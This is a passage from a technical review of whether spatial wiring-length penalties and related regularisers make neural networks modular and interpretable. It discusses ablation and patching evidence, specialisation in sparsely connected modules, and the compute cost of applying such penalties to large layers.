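*Growing Brains* uses a shuffle test that checks only position. In modular addition, removing any one module ruined most sums, and removing a group of neurons with mixed selectivity is likely to cause similarly broad damage.

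### Choosing what to silence

Testing a spatial module means silencing a whole patch chosen by position, which the Topo-Omni experiments did not do. Blauch and colleagues did, and it also impaired performance outside the patch's preferred domain. Blauch calls this wider damage comparatively small in Carnegie Mellon University's account of the work. Experiments therefore have to measure how much silencing a patch affects other domains.

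*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses two measures to test whether clusters of neurons do distinct jobs. The researchers set all the weights into and out of a cluster to zero, then recorded the overall drop in accuracy and the range of the drops across classes. Suppose a network recognises ten classes equally often. If silencing a cluster lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on every class, the overall drop is 10 and the range is 0. If it lowers accuracy by 50 points on two classes and has no effect on the other eight, the overall drop is still 10, but the range is 50. The researchers compared both measures with those for random groups of neurons, since removing any neurons can reduce accuracy.

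A missing effect is harder to interpret, because if two groups can each do the same job, silencing either one alone changes nothing. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites work showing that experiments that make one lesion at a time can mislead, even when two lesions damage different abilities.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented and describe two 200-neuron networks that both perform tasks A and B. One was trained with a length penalty and has a compact patch of 20 neurons for each task. The other was trained with an L1 penalty, so its neurons' positions are arbitrary, and the fairest comparison uses the 20 neurons most selective for each task.

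| Network (invented) | Neurons silenced | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | None | 95% | 94% |
| Length penalty | Patch A | 52% | 91% |
| Length penalty | Patch B | 90% | 55% |
| Length penalty | 20 random neurons | 88% | 87% |
| L1 | None | 96% | 95% |
| L1 | 20 most selective for A | 55% | 90% |
| L1 | 20 most selective for B | 91% | 57% |
| L1 | 20 random neurons | 89% | 88% |

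Silencing patch A lowers the score on task A by 43 points and on task B by 3. Silencing patch B lowers the score on task B by 39 points and on task A by only 5. The second result makes it unlikely that the first arose only because task A is more fragile and would be impaired by almost any damage. Silencing either patch also harms the other task less than silencing 20 random neurons does. If the patches also pass a shuffle test, the length-penalty network meets the first four conditions.

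It barely meets the fifth. Silencing a group damages its own task more than the other task, by an average of 37 points for the patches and 34.5 points for the selective neurons in the L1 network. Another random seed could reverse that 2.5-point gap. In that case, the length penalty would have gathered two modules that L1 training produces anyway. If silencing the selective neurons in the L1 network had reduced performance on both tasks to about 60%, the penalty would have separated the functions as well.

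### Activation patching in vision transformers

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether a weight-smoothness loss makes vision transformers easier to separate into parts. They trained three networks at each of three strengths of the loss, on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. For each of 20 categories, they found the 16 neurons in a middle layer that responded most strongly. They copied those neurons' activations from a run on an image of the category into a run on an image of something else, and measured how much the output scores changed. The patching ratio is this change divided by the change from copying the activations of 16 random neurons.

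| Strength of the loss | Patching ratio | Average distance between the 16 neurons | Selectivity of single neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

Selectivity here is 1 for a neuron that responds to a single category and 0 for one that responds equally to all. A neuron that spread its activation evenly over 34 of the 100 categories would score 0.234, so the average neuron was far from specialised at every setting. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the loss concentrates causal influence in spatially local structures without making individual neurons more selective.

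The distances give little support for the description "spatially local". Ranka and colleagues chose the neurons by activation, not position, then measured how close together they were. At the strongest setting, the neurons were 6.1% closer together than without the loss. On the same 16-by-24 sheet, 16 random neurons are 10.62 steps apart on average, while 16 neurons in a solid 4-by-4 block would be 2.1 steps apart. The chosen neurons were therefore only about 8% of the way from a random scatter to a compact block.

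At the middle setting, the distance had not measurably changed (p = 0.66), but the patching ratio had already gone through just over half of its total rise. Something other than the spatial grouping of these neurons must have caused that part of the rise.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper's main p-value, p < 0.0001, suggests. That test uses 60 measurements, from 20 categories in each of three networks, but measurements from the same network are not independent because they share its weights. A test on the network averages gave p = 0.082. All three networks at the strongest setting had ratios above 2.5, so the rise may well be real, but three networks per setting are too few to be confident of it.

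Even a real rise in the ratio may not mean that the chosen neurons gained influence, because the ratio also rises when random neurons become less influential. For example, if the chosen neurons change the output by 0.6 with or without the loss, but the effect of random neurons falls from 0.36 to 0.22, the ratio rises from about 1.7 to 2.7. Ranka and colleagues report the two effects separately only for the strongest setting. They also use the absolute change in the scores, which does not show whether patching pushed the network towards the category or away from it.

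Unlike most researchers who study spatial penalties, Ranka and colleagues chose equally large groups by the same rule in networks trained with and without the loss, as the fifth condition requires. But they silenced no neurons and did not measure whether a group could change without impairing recognition of other categories.

### A different loss from TopoNets

Ranka and colleagues present their loss as the one from *TopoNets*, but they attribute that paper to Khosla and others instead of Deb and colleagues. The formula they print is also different:

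smoothness loss = α × sum over neighbouring neurons of (squared length of the difference between their weight vectors).

Halving every weight cuts this loss to a quarter but would not change the cosine similarity in TopoNets. Ranka and colleagues applied the loss to the output weights of the attention layers, while Deb and colleagues applied theirs to the feedforward blocks of their vision transformer. The patching results may therefore not carry over to TopoNets.

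The printed formula favours small weights, yet the typical weight size was 27% larger at the strongest setting than without the loss. This does not contradict the formula, because neighbours can share large weights without penalty, but one would not expect it from the penalty alone. It is therefore less certain how the loss behaved in practice.

The rise did not appear in a smaller, four-layer transformer. Its patching ratio was 1.19 without the loss, 1.42 at a strength of 0.1 and 1.12 at a strength of 1, with one network per setting. Ranka and colleagues suggest that four layers may be too few for such circuits to form, but the two transformers also differed in width, accuracy and length of training.

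They also trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of features meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. At the strongest setting, 11% fewer features were active at a time. However, differences in accuracy could account for 72% of the variation in the number of active features across the nine networks, and the features were hardly more selective for single categories. The paper describes autoencoders that keep 32 features active at a time but reports averages above 1,100, so it is unclear what the 11% refers to.

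### Separate wiring with shared work

A length penalty can leave few connections between groups, but the groups may still not work separately. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Béna and Goodman built the modules in by hand to test whether groups with few connections between them work separately. They extended the work in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025).

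The networks have two recurrent modules, each densely connected inside. Each module receives its own handwritten digit. The network has to output the first module's digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the second module's digit otherwise. The modules could divide this work almost completely, because they only need to exchange whether each digit is odd or even.

The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist. For two equal modules, Newman's Q is then

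Q = (1 − p) / (2 × (1 + p)),

which runs from 0 when every connection exists to 0.5 when none does. In the published version, each module has 25 neurons, so there are 625 possible connections in each direction. A Q of 0.4 leaves about 69 of them, and a Q of 0.49 leaves about 6.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Probing:** they trained a separate small network to identify each digit from the activity of one module.
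- **Ablation:** they trained a readout to identify both digits from both modules, then silenced one module and measured the loss for each digit.
- **Correlation:** they held one digit fixed, varied the other and checked how similar the module's activity remained.

Each measure gives a score from 0 to 1, corrected for chance. Suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 50% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the corrected values are 0.89 and 0.44. If the second module has the same scores for its own digit and the other digit, the network's specialisation is the difference, about 0.44. Specialisation would be 1 if each module carried all the information about its own digit and none about the other.

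Even networks with a Q above 0.4 specialised only weakly, and all three measures rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. The 2021 version, which used 100 neurons per module and somewhat different measures, gave a similar result, with two of its measures beginning to rise only above a Q of 0.49. A few dozen connections between the modules were evidently enough for them to share work that they could have divided.

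Most Q scores from spatial penalties are therefore weak evidence that modules do distinct jobs. The scores are not directly comparable, because the maximum depends on the number of groups, but 0.4 is 80% of the maximum for two groups. Béna and Goodman also looked only at the two modules they had built, so they could have missed functional groups spread across both.

### When modules specialise

Other properties of the networks and inputs mattered as much as the number of connections. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were strongly related, since recognising one then revealed much about the other. Specialisation increased when the modules had fewer neurons or fewer connections between them. When both modules saw both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and specialisation appeared at roughly the size where one module became too small to recognise both digits alone.

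A length penalty may therefore also encourage distinct jobs by removing weights, leaving each group with too little capacity to do everything. An L1 penalty also removes weights, so it could have the same effect without any geometry. Béna and Goodman note that brain-inspired modular training and the networks of Achterberg and colleagues both used something besides the connection cost to obtain modules, namely swaps in the first case and communicability in the second.

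Specialisation also changed while a network was processing its input. When the modules had many connections between them, specialisation fell as soon as they began to exchange signals. If only one module received a digit, the other began to specialise in that digit too. Silencing a group at one moment could therefore reveal a distinct job that disappears a few steps later.

A more direct approach is to penalise shared information. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* trained recurrent networks to reduce the mutual information between two groups of neurons, which is how much one group's activity reveals about the other's. The groups became functionally specialised before their wiring separated. On a memory task with two independent channels, networks trained without this penalty developed mixed selectivity, even though the task was easy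 to divide.

### Separate work without a wiring cost

Functional modules can also form in networks with no spatial layout. Yang and colleagues found them in small recurrent networks, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports them in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The language models were trained without a wiring cost.

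The researchers used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. To estimate each neuron's importance, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two questions by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the difference and affects the answer.

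For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in both sets. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each set had 1,000 neurons, two tasks in the same domain would share about 229 and two tasks in different domains about 58, both far more than the one or so expected by chance. Since two tasks in the same domain typically share less than a quarter of their most important neurons, a domain is not a fixed block of neurons.

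Han and colleagues then disrupted the neurons chosen for one task and tested the model on a different task. In the main experiment, they replaced each activation with its value for the altered version of the question. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, they also set the activations to zero. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Replaced: same domain | Replaced: other domains | Zeroed: same domain | Zeroed: other domains |
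|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Across all pairs of tasks, replacement lowered accuracy by 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. The difference was significant for every domain except social reasoning. Replacement is a severe test because the new activations favour the wrong answer. Zeroing, which is closer to silencing the neurons, lowered accuracy much less but showed the same pattern. The neurons influence the answers in their own domain, but the models can often answer correctly without them.

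The separation also depends on how many neurons the researchers disrupt. Replacing the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43 points within a domain and about 17 across domains. Distinct functions are therefore concentrated in a small share of the neurons, and removing a larger group would damage other abilities too.

Han and colleagues checked whether the pattern merely reflected the wording of the tasks. Grouping tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping them by the similarity of their questions scored 0.39 with the best of four similarity measures. GPT-2, a much smaller model that fails the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

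They suggest that separate neurons reduce interference, both when a model has to reason in several ways at once and when learning one ability might disturb another. Whatever the cause, these models already meet the third and fourth conditions to a fair extent. If researchers gave a similar language model a spatial layout and found that silencing one patch impaired only grammar, ordinary training could account for the separation. To show that the penalty did more than gather those neurons in one place, they would have to repeat the experiment on a model trained without the penalty, silencing the neurons that best isolate grammar.

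## What happens as networks grow

In a large network, a spatial penalty could take too long to compute, reduce performance too much, or stop producing modules. Nearly all the evidence on length penalties comes from networks with at most a few hundred neurons per layer, so for larger networks we have to rely partly on arithmetic.

### The computing cost of one large layer

A layer in which 4,096 neurons feed 16,384 others has about 67 million weights. This is a plausible size for a feedforward block in a language model with several billion parameters.

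| Calculation | Size for this layer | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | 67 million terms | With the number of weights |
| Activation similarity, all pairs of the 16,384 neurons | 134 million correlations | With the square of the number of neurons |
| Activation similarity, five neighbourhoods of 121 neurons | 36,300 correlations | With the square of the neighbourhood's size |
| Communicability, recurrent layer of 4,096 neurons | 69 billion multiplications, several times over | With the cube of the number of neurons |
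| One round of swaps among the 16,384 neurons, with k = 30 | About 491,000 candidate swaps | With the number of neurons times k |

The length penalty takes little compute. The layer performs 67 million multiplications for every token, but training computes the penalty only once per step. With a million tokens per step, the penalty adds roughly a millionth to the layer's work. Storing the distances would take as much memory as the weights, but the computer can instead recalculate each one from the neurons' coordinates. A weight-smoothness loss also takes little compute because it too depends only on the weights.

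Activation similarity depends on the data, so computing it takes more work as the number of tokens grows. Comparing every pair of the 16,384 neurons would take about twice as many multiplications as running the layer on the same tokens. Rathi and colleagues avoided comparing every pair in TopoLM by sampling five small neighbourhoods per batch. On a sheet of 128 by 128 neurons, five neighbourhoods cover at most 3.7% of the neurons, compared with up to 77% of a TopoLM sheet. Matching TopoLM's coverage would take about 21 times as many neighbourhoods, or 760,000 correlations, which is still very little computation. But the loss would compare only neurons within 11 places of each other, so any larger-scale organisation would have to arise indirectly.

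Communicability takes the most computation. Its matrix exponential multiplies a table of weights by itself, which requires a square table. The weights between the neurons of one recurrent layer form a square table, but a 4,096 by 16,384 table of weights between two layers is not square, so it has no matrix exponential. Treating the two layers as one network of 20,480 neurons would make the table square, but if signals run only forwards, the only route between two connected neurons is their direct connection. The communicability of that connection is then just its normalised weight, so the factor no longer measures indirect communication.

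In recurrent networks, computing the penalty's matrix exponential takes more work than ordinary training once the layer is wide enough. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes as much computation as running a recurrent layer of n neurons for n time steps. The networks in *Paying the price for reach* train on batches of 128 trials with 50 time steps each, or 6,400 time steps per batch. If the exponential takes ten matrix multiplications, it adds the equivalent of 2,000 time steps for a layer of 200 neurons and almost 41,000 for a layer of 4,096.

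The mouse dataset that Shakiba and colleagues used contains positions, connections and activity for nearly 12,000 neurons, but their main tests used 312. Including all 12,000 would make the matrix exponential take about 57,000 times as much computation, so the size of these networks is limited by computation rather than by the available data.

### Swaps and the residual stream

Swapping hidden neurons within a feedforward block is also computationally feasible. Setting k = 30 would select only 0.2% of the 16,384 neurons, compared with 30% of a layer of 100. Selecting 30% would produce about 80 million candidate swaps. Evaluating each one involves two neurons' combined 16,384 incoming and outgoing connections, or about 1.3 trillion terms across all candidates. By comparison, the layer's forward pass on a million tokens takes 67 trillion multiplications, and swaps happen only about every 200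 steps. However, the algorithm makes its swaps one after another, which could waste much of the speed of parallel hardware, and Nainani found that swaps raised memory use even in a small classifier.

The residual stream is a bigger obstacle. As Liu and colleagues explain, all the layers that read from it or add to it must use the same ordering of its entries. In a 32-layer transformer whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, swapping two of them means exchanging rows or columns in about 194 weight matrices. Each layer has six: the query, key, value and attention output matrices, and two in the feedforward block. The other two matrices turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions.

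A computer can do this quickly, but one ordering has to suit all 194 tables, and with more layers, an ordering that improves some tables is more likely to worsen others. Liu and colleagues' model had only two layers. They also removed layer normalisation, and doing without it may be much harder in a deep model.

### From 50 to 200 recurrent neurons

*Paying the price for reach* (2025) is one of the few studies to vary network size and penalty strength together. Its recurrent networks had 50, 100 or 200 neurons and were trained with the penalty on weight times distance times communicability, at strengths from 0.01 to 0.25. Each combination of size and strength was trained 20 times.

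The task is a foraging game. The network receives one of four seasons as input for 20 time steps and, after a 10-step delay, one of six food colours for another 20. It must output whether to eat. Yellow food is always safe, black food is never safe, and each of the other colours is safe in just one season.

All three sizes reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy at low to moderate penalty strengths. The smallest network stayed above 90% at every strength. The network of 200 neurons fell to 88.3% at a strength of 0.16, then recovered to 91.3% at 0.25, the highest of the three. The differences between sizes were not statistically significant at any strength.

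These accuracies are less impressive when compared with a strategy that needs no memory. If seasons and colours are equally common, a network that always eats yellow food and refuses everything else is right five times out of six, or 83.3% of the time. Fourteen such networks and six perfect ones would average 88.3%. Strong penalties may therefore have stopped many of the networks from using the season at all, though it is impossible to tell how many from the average alone.

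The structure of the networks differed more clearly by size:

| Measure | 50 neurons | 100 and 200 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Strength with the highest accuracy | 0.03 | 0.05 and 0.01 |
| Newman's Q at weak penalties | About 0.26 | Significantly lower |
| Change in Q as the penalty rises | Falls, then rises | Rises to about 0.15–0.18 |
| Median connection length as the penalty rises | Falls | Falls |

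The paper recommends strengths between 0.05 and 0.10, where the networks were sparser, more modular and more small-world but could still exceed 95% accuracy. It also concludes that the best strength falls as networks grow, but its accuracy results do not show this. As the networks grew, the strength that gave the highest accuracy rose from 0.03 to 0.05 and then fell to 0.01, and network size made no significant difference to accuracy.

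The same penalty strength also puts different pressure on weights in networks of different sizes. With equal weights, the communicability of each pair of neurons is about a quarter as large in the network of 200 as in the network of 50. If the grid spacing stays the same, connections in the larger network are about one and a half times as long on average. Together, these differences make the initial penalty on a given weight less than half as large in the larger network. Dividing distances by their average, as *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* does, would remove the difference in length but not the difference in communicability. A range of penalty strengths recommended for one network is therefore hard to apply to another, even one of the same kind.

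Whether modules survive growth is even less certain. The penalty raised Q in the larger networks, but Q stayed lower than in the smallest network with hardly any penalty. It was also well below the values at which Béna and Goodman's modules began to specialise, although the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. The study measured wiring without silencing any groups and had no L1 networks for comparison, but it showed that a communicability-weighted penalty still shortens connections at 200 neurons. The largest network has 40,000 recurrent weights, while the single layer above has about 1,700 times as many.

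### Modules without positions

If spatial penalties became less effective at producing modules in large networks, a method that doesn't assign positions to neurons might do better. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* describes such a method. Its main networks have three hidden layers of 32 neurons and learn four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output.

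During training, each hidden neuron's activation receives random noise. The hidden neurons divide into four groups, one per function, when the noise grows with the neuron's activation, but the wiring stays mixed when the noise has the same strength for every neuron.

The difference comes from what the noise penalises. In a network with one hidden layer, constant noise acts like a penalty on squared weights, and spreading two inputs over the same neurons does not raise that penalty. Noise that grows with activation makes it costly for a strongly active neuron to have large outgoing weights. The researchers turned this into an ordinary penalty that needs no noise:

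penalty = sum over connections of (weight² × activation² of the sending neuron).

This penalty also produced the four groups, while a plain penalty on squared weights did not. The effect was much weaker with tanh and sigmoid neurons, whose activations level off. When the task required combining two of the inputs before applying the functions, the trained network mixed them in its first layer and kept four separate groups afterwards. The penalty therefore doesn't need to include distance to produce modular wiring, at least when the task divides this cleanly. Distance may still be needed to place the groups in a readable layout.

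### More independent parts need more data

The same study then increased the number of independent functions, D, and widened the hidden layers in proportion. The number of training examples needed before modules appeared grew exponentially with D.

The researchers explain this with a geometric argument. To discover that an output does not depend on a certain input, a network without prior knowledge has to compare examples that lie close together. Suppose it needs about βD examples inside a small cube, where β allows for error, and the cube spans a fraction f of the range of each input. The cube then contains only a fraction f^D of all the examples, so the total needed is roughly

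examples needed = β × D × (1/f)^D.

With β = 2 and f = ½, learning a task with four inputs takes 128 examples, one with eight takes 4,096, and one with sixteen takes about 2.1 million. A learner told in advance which input belongs to which output would have D separate one-input problems, and could learn them all from the same small set of examples.

This argument does not depend on the particular penalty, so it should also apply to length penalties, as long as the network remains free to learn functions that do not divide into independent parts. D is the number of independent parts in the task, so widening a network without changing its task does not increase D, though training a larger network on a richer task may. Real data may also be easier than the data assumed in the argument, because real inputs are rarely independent and seldom cover the full range of possibilities. The experiments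 used artificial functions with random inputs, so we cannot infer from them how much text a language model would need.

Building the modules in beforehand avoided some of this difficulty. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on two opposite quarters of a disc and tested them on the other two. A network with a separate channel for each input usually predicted the test quarters almost as well as the training quarters, while a fully connected network did not. But in two or three of 20 starts, the modular network learned a different function that fitted the training data and failed elsewhere.

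### Imposing modules on recurrent connections

Built-in structure helps less when it governs the connections between hidden neurons. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) studied recurrent networks whose neurons each contain several internal memory units. They gave each neuron a fixed number of connections and chose where those connections came from.

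Giving each neuron related inputs improved accuracy over random inputs. For spoken digits, the related inputs were neighbouring sound frequencies, and the gain was 2.5 percentage points with 110 neurons. For hand gestures, they were signals for one direction of motion, and the gain was 7.3 points with 128 neurons. Scrambling the order of the inputs removed this advantage. As networks grew, the advantage shrank on spoken digits, to a non-significant 1.1 points with 310 neurons, but increased on gestures over the range tested.

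They then kept the inputs the same and rearranged the recurrent connections in three ways:

- **Strict modules:** neurons receive recurrent signals only from neurons in the same input group.
- **Flexible modules:** 90% of the recurrent connections stay inside the group and the rest come from outside.
- **Small-world wiring:** neurons sit on a ring, ordered by their preferred inputs, and 10% of their recurrent connections are shortcuts to distant neurons.

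Adorante and colleagues report that none of these gave a consistent improvement over random recurrent connections, at any network size or on either kind of task, but they don't give accuracies. They suggest this is because modular and small-world patterns are efficient when long connections add wiring cost, whereas the neurons in their networks have no positions and so no wire length to save. They did not test this explanation by adding a wiring cost.

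There may also be a simpler explanation. In the reference network for spoken digits, only about 10 of each neuron's 84 connections were recurrent, so rearranging them could not change much. More encouragingly, Adorante and colleagues summarise the result as no change in performance, which suggests that cutting every recurrent connection between groups did little harm. Someone who wants separable parts for interpretation would accept that result, provided the groups then did distinct jobs.

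### Finding modules nobody can see

Liu and colleagues found their modules by looking at diagrams, which is impossible with 67 million connections. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* tested an automatic method that builds on the Louvain algorithm, a fast approximate search for the division with the highest Q. In layered networks, that search tends to split a module between layers, partly because each input connects to so many neurons.

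The improved version therefore leaves out the inputs at first and assigns them afterwards. It then merges neighbouring groups as long as this raises the sum of two scores. One is isolation, the share of a group's total connection weight that stays inside the group. The other is the agreement between groups based on wiring and groups based on correlated activity. Merging raised isolation by 16.8% and agreement by 33.7% on average.

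The Louvain search scales well, but finding the activity groups requires correlations between all pairs of neurons, and this computation grows quadratically, as described above. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle tested the method on networks with 64 hidden neurons. To limit the loss of performance, they raised the penalty gradually between 20% and 30% of the way through training, pruned the network, and then trained it for two million more frames without the penalty. This improved the results, but success in the obstacle tasks still fell by more than a tenth.

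### The largest tests so far

The table lists the largest networks discussed here for which there is some comparison of performance.

| Penalty | Network | Task | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty with swaps | 400 recurrent neurons | 20 cognitive tasks | Better than L1 at equal sparsity on a sheet, similar on a line |
| Length times communicability | 312 recurrent neurons | Three short decision tasks | Unclear, because the L1 networks stayed near chance on two of them |
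| Activation similarity, from scratch | TopoLM, about 125 million parameters | Predicting web text | Perplexity of 21.7, against 19.4 |
| Activation similarity, by fine-tuning | Topo-Omni, about 3 billion parameters | Questions about images and sound | 43.78% correct, against 43.70% |
| Weight smoothness | GPT-Neo and NanoGPT, about 125 million parameters | Grammatical judgements | Similar or slightly lower |

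The number of weights differs more than a hundredfold between the first two rows and the rest. Two other networks with length penalties were somewhat larger than those in the table. Zhou and colleagues applied brain-inspired modular training to four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The vision model of Blauch and colleagues had three layers of 2,048 neurons, with about 12.6 million possible recurrent connections, but it relied on a frozen ResNet-50 to process the images first. Deb and colleagues could not include this model in their ImageNet comparison because nobody had scaled it to that dataset.

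The communicability results, which come from networks of only 312 neurons, are also fragile. When Shakiba and colleagues allowed only positive recurrent weights, every network with random starting weights fell to about chance on all three tasks, whatever its penalty or layout. Networks with starting weights based on mouse activity still scored between 80% and 100%. At this size, the starting weights can determine whether a network learns at all, which makes it hard to measure how much the penalty reduces performance.

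Nobody seems to have published a language model beyond toy size trained with a penalty on connection length. TopoLM comes closest, but its loss does not include connection length. Liu and colleagues did train a transformer with a length penalty, but it had two layers and vectors of only 32 entries, and its task was just to infer a multiplier from one worked example and apply it to a new number.

The shared residual stream, layer normalisation and an unknown loss of performance are likely reasons for this gap. Computing time does not explain it, since the penalty would add almost no computation to training. The easiest place to begin would be the hidden neurons of feedforward blocks, which are not part of the residual stream. Researchers could fix the positions of the residual entries, train one model with a length penalty and another with an L1 penalty of the same average strength, and compare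 them at equal sparsity.
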